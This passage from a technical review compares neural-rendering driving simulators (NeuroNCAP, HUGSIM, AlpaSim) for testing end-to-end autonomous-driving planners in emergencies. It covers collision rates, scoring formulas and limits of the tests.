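Here $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th point or blob on the line and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front of that point or blob. If the line meets a blob with opacity 0.6 and then a solid wall, the pixel's colour is 60 percent the blob's and 40 percent the wall's. Training adjusts the model until its pictures match the recorded ones.

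The simulator stores each moving vehicle in its own box, separate from the street. Researchers can delete a box or send it along a different path, so a car that was driving in the next lane can stand still in front of the ego vehicle. At each step, the simulator draws the camera images, the planner proposes a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration. A simple vehicle model then calculates the ego vehicle's new position, and the simulator draws the next images from there.

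### NeuroNCAP: three collision courses

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used a NeRF in *NeuroNCAP* to stage tests inspired by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. They chose 14 nuScenes recordings of about 20 seconds each. In each scene they removed the moving road users and put one vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle, which would crash after about four seconds if it held its speed and steering.

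In the stationary test, the inserted vehicle is stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner can brake or steer around it. In the frontal test, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane, and the planner has to steer away because braking only softens the impact. In the side test, a vehicle crosses at a right angle, much like CARLA's red-light runner. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the inserted vehicle's position, angle and speed.

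Unlike CARLA's driving score, the NeuroNCAP score takes impact speed into account. A run without a collision earns 5 points. Any other run earns

$$4 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the speed at which the two vehicles meet and $v_r$ is the speed at which they would have met if the planner had done nothing. If two cars approach each other at 10 m/s each, $v_r$ is 20 m/s. An ego vehicle that stops before the other car hits it reduces the impact to 10 m/s and earns 2 points.

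The test used two planners, UniAD and VAD, both trained on the human driving in nuScenes. UniAD normally includes a correction step that shifts its planned positions away from where it predicts other objects will be. Ljungbergh and colleagues built a similar step for VAD and tested both planners with and without the correction. For comparison, they also wrote a simple braking rule that uses the planners' detections. The rule keeps the car at a constant speed and brakes if an object is less than two seconds ahead and within 2 metres of the car's centre line. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

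| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| VAD without correction | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 68.7 |

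Without correction, the planners barely slowed down. UniAD averaged 0.10 points in the frontal test, and the 1.6 percent of runs without a collision account for 0.08 of that. The braking rule crashed in every frontal run but averaged 1.80 points with UniAD's detections, so it cut the impact speed by about 45 percent.

The braking rule avoided most of the stationary crashes using the same detections, so poor detection can't explain them. UniAD located the stationary vehicle at least 97 percent of the time from 5 to 25 metres away. At Fail2Drive's blocked roads, TransFuser++ also detected a vehicle and still planned to drive on. This failure to respond to a detected vehicle therefore isn't limited to CARLA's images or its expert programs.

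Ljungbergh and colleagues blame covariate shift between ordinary driving and their staged scenes. The copycat problem may also contribute, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

The correction step helped most with stationary vehicles, but it adjusts each planned position separately and doesn't fully allow for the ego vehicle's width and length. Sometimes it moved the path too little, and the cars scraped each other. In other runs it pushed positions in the wrong direction, so the ego vehicle steered into the other car and accelerated just before impact.

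The team also ran the planners on rendered copies of the original recordings to check whether the rendered pictures had confused them. UniAD's average planning error three seconds ahead rose only from 1.16 to 1.24 metres, and its detection score was practically unchanged. VAD's detection score fell somewhat more, from 0.449 to 0.413. Errors in the pictures are visible mainly when another vehicle is very close, by which time a safe planner should already have reacted.

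### Later results on the same test

Newer planners have done better on NeuroNCAP. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) presents a planner built on a model that generates driving video. The planner scored 2.38 in the frontal test, compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction.

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, tried to add the missing emergencies to the training data. They turned ordinary nuScenes recordings into scenes with a vehicle on a collision course and paired each scene with a path that avoids the collision by braking or swerving. They then fine-tuned two planners on 100 of these scenes and 100 ordinary ones. SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent, while UniAD improved only modestly.

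Like KING's retraining experiment in CARLA, the SparseDrive result supports the view that rare events are missing from the training data. But the team also added nine evasive paths to the 18 standard ones on which SparseDrive bases its plans, so the improvement comes from both the new examples and the new paths. They also kept the version from the second of five training rounds because it drove best in closed-loop tests. If they used NeuroNCAP for those tests, the result is somewhat inflated.

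UniAD's plans for held-out emergencies improved substantially in open-loop tests, but its driving hardly improved. This is another case in which matching recorded paths more closely didn't make a planner much safer.

### HUGSIM: cars that stop, reverse or attack

*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses Gaussian splatting to rebuild more than 70 scenes from four collections of real recordings. The simulator runs in real time. It also uses cars reconstructed from photographs taken from every side, because traffic recordings often show only some sides of a car.

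HUGSIM has four levels of difficulty. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) lists 80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme scenarios. Easy scenarios contain no moving vehicles or only replayed traffic. In one medium scenario, a vehicle ahead suddenly stops, which closely matches CARLA's braking car. The other medium scenarios have a stationary or slow vehicle. Hard scenarios include cars driving in reverse and an oncoming car that tries to hit the ego vehicle. Extreme scenarios add sudden lane changes and more frequent attacks.

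The simulator chooses the attacking cars' paths during the run. It generates possible paths for each car, predicts where the ego vehicle will go, and favours a path that comes close to the ego vehicle without hitting other inserted cars. KING, by contrast, changes the other cars' paths only between runs.

The HUGSIM score is

$$R_c \times \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} NC_t \cdot DAC_t \cdot Q_t$$

where $R_c$ is the completed share of the route and $T$ is the number of time steps. $NC_t$ and $DAC_t$ show whether the car avoids collisions and stays on the drivable area, and $Q_t$ is a weighted average of comfort and time to a possible collision. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. LTF is a version of TransFuser without LiDAR, trained here on real recordings.

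| Level | UniAD | VAD | LTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.487 | 0.243 | 0.528 |
| Medium | 0.295 | 0.099 | 0.246 |
| Hard | 0.273 | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| Extreme | 0.143 | 0.082 | 0.081 |

The planners' scores fall when dangerous vehicles appear, but they also struggled on easy scenes. UniAD scored only 0.047 on those from KITTI-360, a German dataset with narrow streets, many parked cars, and images quite different from those the planners trained on. A low HUGSIM score can therefore come from unfamiliar streets or cameras as well as from poor emergency driving.

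Zhou and colleagues give no separate result for the car that suddenly stops, but they describe a typical failure in which a planner detects the vehicle ahead, does nothing until it is very close, and then turns sharply. They attribute UniAD's lead in the more complex scenes to its correction step, an explanation that fits the NeuroNCAP results.

Some of the scenarios require little attention to traffic. *Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that the 87 scenarios based on nuScenes come from only 12 mostly straight routes. A planner without cameras could compete with camera-based planners on these scenarios.

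### AlpaSim and the 2026 challenge

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open simulator, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It converts driving logs into a neural model for the camera images and a separate ground surface and map for detecting collisions and departures from the road (*OpenLongTail*, 2026). In *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), KE:SAI describes the challenge it organised with NVIDIA and a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. Planners drive in thousands of private scenes from Europe, Asia and the United States. They must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second.

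On the track with the most varied recordings, the other road users replay their recorded movements. A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route corridor. Otherwise, the score depends on progress and reaches its maximum at 80 percent of the distance the human driver covered.

The challenge therefore tests ordinary driving much more than emergencies. A recorded driver may have braked hard for someone, but the organisers do not insert vehicles to force a collision. Replaying the traffic also creates a danger, because a car behind the ego vehicle won't slow down if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did.

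KE:SAI's November 2026 imitation-learned policy is a new version of TransFuser with 68 million parameters and only a front camera. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on one machine with eight H100 processors, then tested the same weights on six benchmarks. In the last training stage, KE:SAI hid each of the three target points 91 percent of the time. About three quarters of the examples therefore contained no target point (0.91³ ≈ 0.75), so the network couldn't rely on the points instead of its camera.

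*Argus* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this policy scored 78.4 out of 100 on AlpaSim's more varied track. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which has 10.5 billion parameters and was trained on 80,000 hours of driving, scored 56.0. These scores measure overall driving, so they don't show which is better at emergency stops.

### Who brakes in AlpaSim?

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted AlpaSim failures by cause in *Lao Siji*, using 433 scenes with replayed traffic. Their planner, also called Lao Siji, placed third in the challenge and builds on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people already use on the road. The table also includes a TransFuser model from KE:SAI's public repository, very likely the policy just described.

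| Planner | Scenes failed | Left road or route | Front collision | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 349 | 236 | 65 | 48 |
| KE:SAI's TransFuser | 63 | 29 | 31 | 3 |
| Lao Siji | 35 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| Lao Siji without its distance rule | 103 | 19 | 76 | 8 |

UniAD failed mostly by leaving the road or its route, so its low score is weak evidence about its braking. Front collisions made up about half of the KE:SAI model's failures. The comparison favours Lao Siji somewhat, because Gao and colleagues used these scenes to choose its settings.

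Lao Siji's distance rule limits its speed according to the estimated position and motion of the vehicle ahead. Removing it raised the number of front collisions from 15 to 76. Like InterFuser, Lao Siji relies on a hand-written controller for much of its safety. Further training improved its steering but not its braking, and front collisions stayed between 12 and 18 in every training variant. The corrections that the planner received on its own driving never included slowing down, so this result doesn't show that braking is hard to learn.

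Gao and colleagues also tried making the car stop exactly where the human had, and for as long, but this brought no measurable improvement. If the car then set off slightly late, a replayed car could hit it from behind.

Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect while developing Argus, a planner trained by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. An early version, which drove from simple drawn images instead of camera pictures, scored 61.1 on AlpaSim and 75.7 on HUGSIM. After training with replayed traffic, its AlpaSim score rose to 89.3 but its HUGSIM score fell to 71.2. The training also included faster roads, so replayed cars explain only part of the change. Still, a planner can improve on one simulator by adapting to traffic that behaves unlike real traffic.

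The finished camera-based Argus scored 84.2 on AlpaSim, about 6 points more than KE:SAI's imitation-learned policy. Its success rate on NavSafe-∞ was 72.9 percent, against 61.8 percent for the best other camera-based planner in the comparison. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes NavSafe-∞ as 280 safety-relevant scenarios in 28 categories, derived from real driving logs. An imitation-learned version of ReCogDrive passed only 29.4 percent of them.

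The tests differ in where the danger comes from:

| Test | Source of danger | Behaviour of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | Staged: one vehicle on a collision course | Fixed path |
| HUGSIM, easy | Ordinary traffic, if any | Replayed |
| HUGSIM, medium | Staged: stationary, slow or suddenly stopping vehicle | Simple driving rules or constant speed |
| HUGSIM, hard and extreme | Staged: reversing, cutting in or attacking | Attackers adapt to the ego vehicle |
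| AlpaSim challenge, varied track | Ordinary traffic | Replayed |
| NavSafe-∞ | Safety-relevant events from real logs | Varies by event |

### Has CARLA misled researchers?

Several of TransFuser's developers argued in December 2024 that people often assume CARLA's lack of realism is a serious problem. They knew of no evidence that it had produced misleading results. Their main example was the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, which used real sensor data. The organisers entered TransFuser, a method developed entirely in CARLA, as a baseline. It beat most of the 463 competing submissions, and the winning entry extended it. They also pointed to walking robots, drones and indoor navigation, where systems trained entirely in simulation have worked in the real world.

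The NAVSIM result shows that a network design developed in CARLA can work well on real images. The NAVSIM version of TransFuser learned from real recordings, so the result doesn't show that an agent trained in CARLA can drive a real car. It is also weak evidence about emergencies, since good planners score almost the same on NAVSIM's collision check. The developers called the example anecdotal and acknowledged that nobody had convincingly demonstrated comparable transfer from simulation to real driving.

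They also thought simulators based on real data were too easy to replace CARLA, because the best scores at the time were above 90 percent on such simulators and below 10 percent on the hardest CARLA benchmark. That argument has weakened, since UniAD now fails 349 of 433 AlpaSim scenes and even the camera-based Argus officially scores only 53.6 out of 100 on HUGSIM.

Simulators built from camera recordings produce realistic images but simplify other parts of driving. NeuroNCAP's dangerous vehicle follows a fixed path, as many of CARLA's scripted actors do. NeuroNCAP also leaves friction out of its vehicle model and can't render people's moving limbs, so it can't test slippery roads or hidden pedestrians. HUGSIM uses a similar vehicle model and may blur pedestrians. Most of the evidence on slippery roads and hidden pedestrians still comes from CARLA.

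Scoring errors are another problem. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the organisers fixed a fault that had wrongly failed cars for leaving their route corridor, then rescored all official entries. In an earlier version of the challenge, the scoring could record violations in some scenes even when a car followed the human driver's path exactly.

Openpilot's results also raise doubts about how well simulator scores reflect driving on real roads. The system keeps its lane and follows other cars in daily use, yet Gao and colleagues found that the unmodified model often stalled in HUGSIM and completed only 22 percent of the distance on average. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because openpilot wasn't built to follow a route or turn at junctions, and it ran through the team's own control software. Because it stalled so often, it hit little and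 got the best collision score of the seven planners they compared.

Ljungbergh and colleagues call success in their tests necessary but not sufficient for good driving, and Fail2Drive makes a similar point about CARLA. Checking this would require running the same planner through the same staged event in a simulator and on a test track, then comparing when it brakes and how fast it hits a dummy target. Argus has not yet been tested on images from a deployed car's cameras, which would be a simpler test. KE:SAI has introduced a research vehicle for real-world tests that could provide some of the missing evidence.
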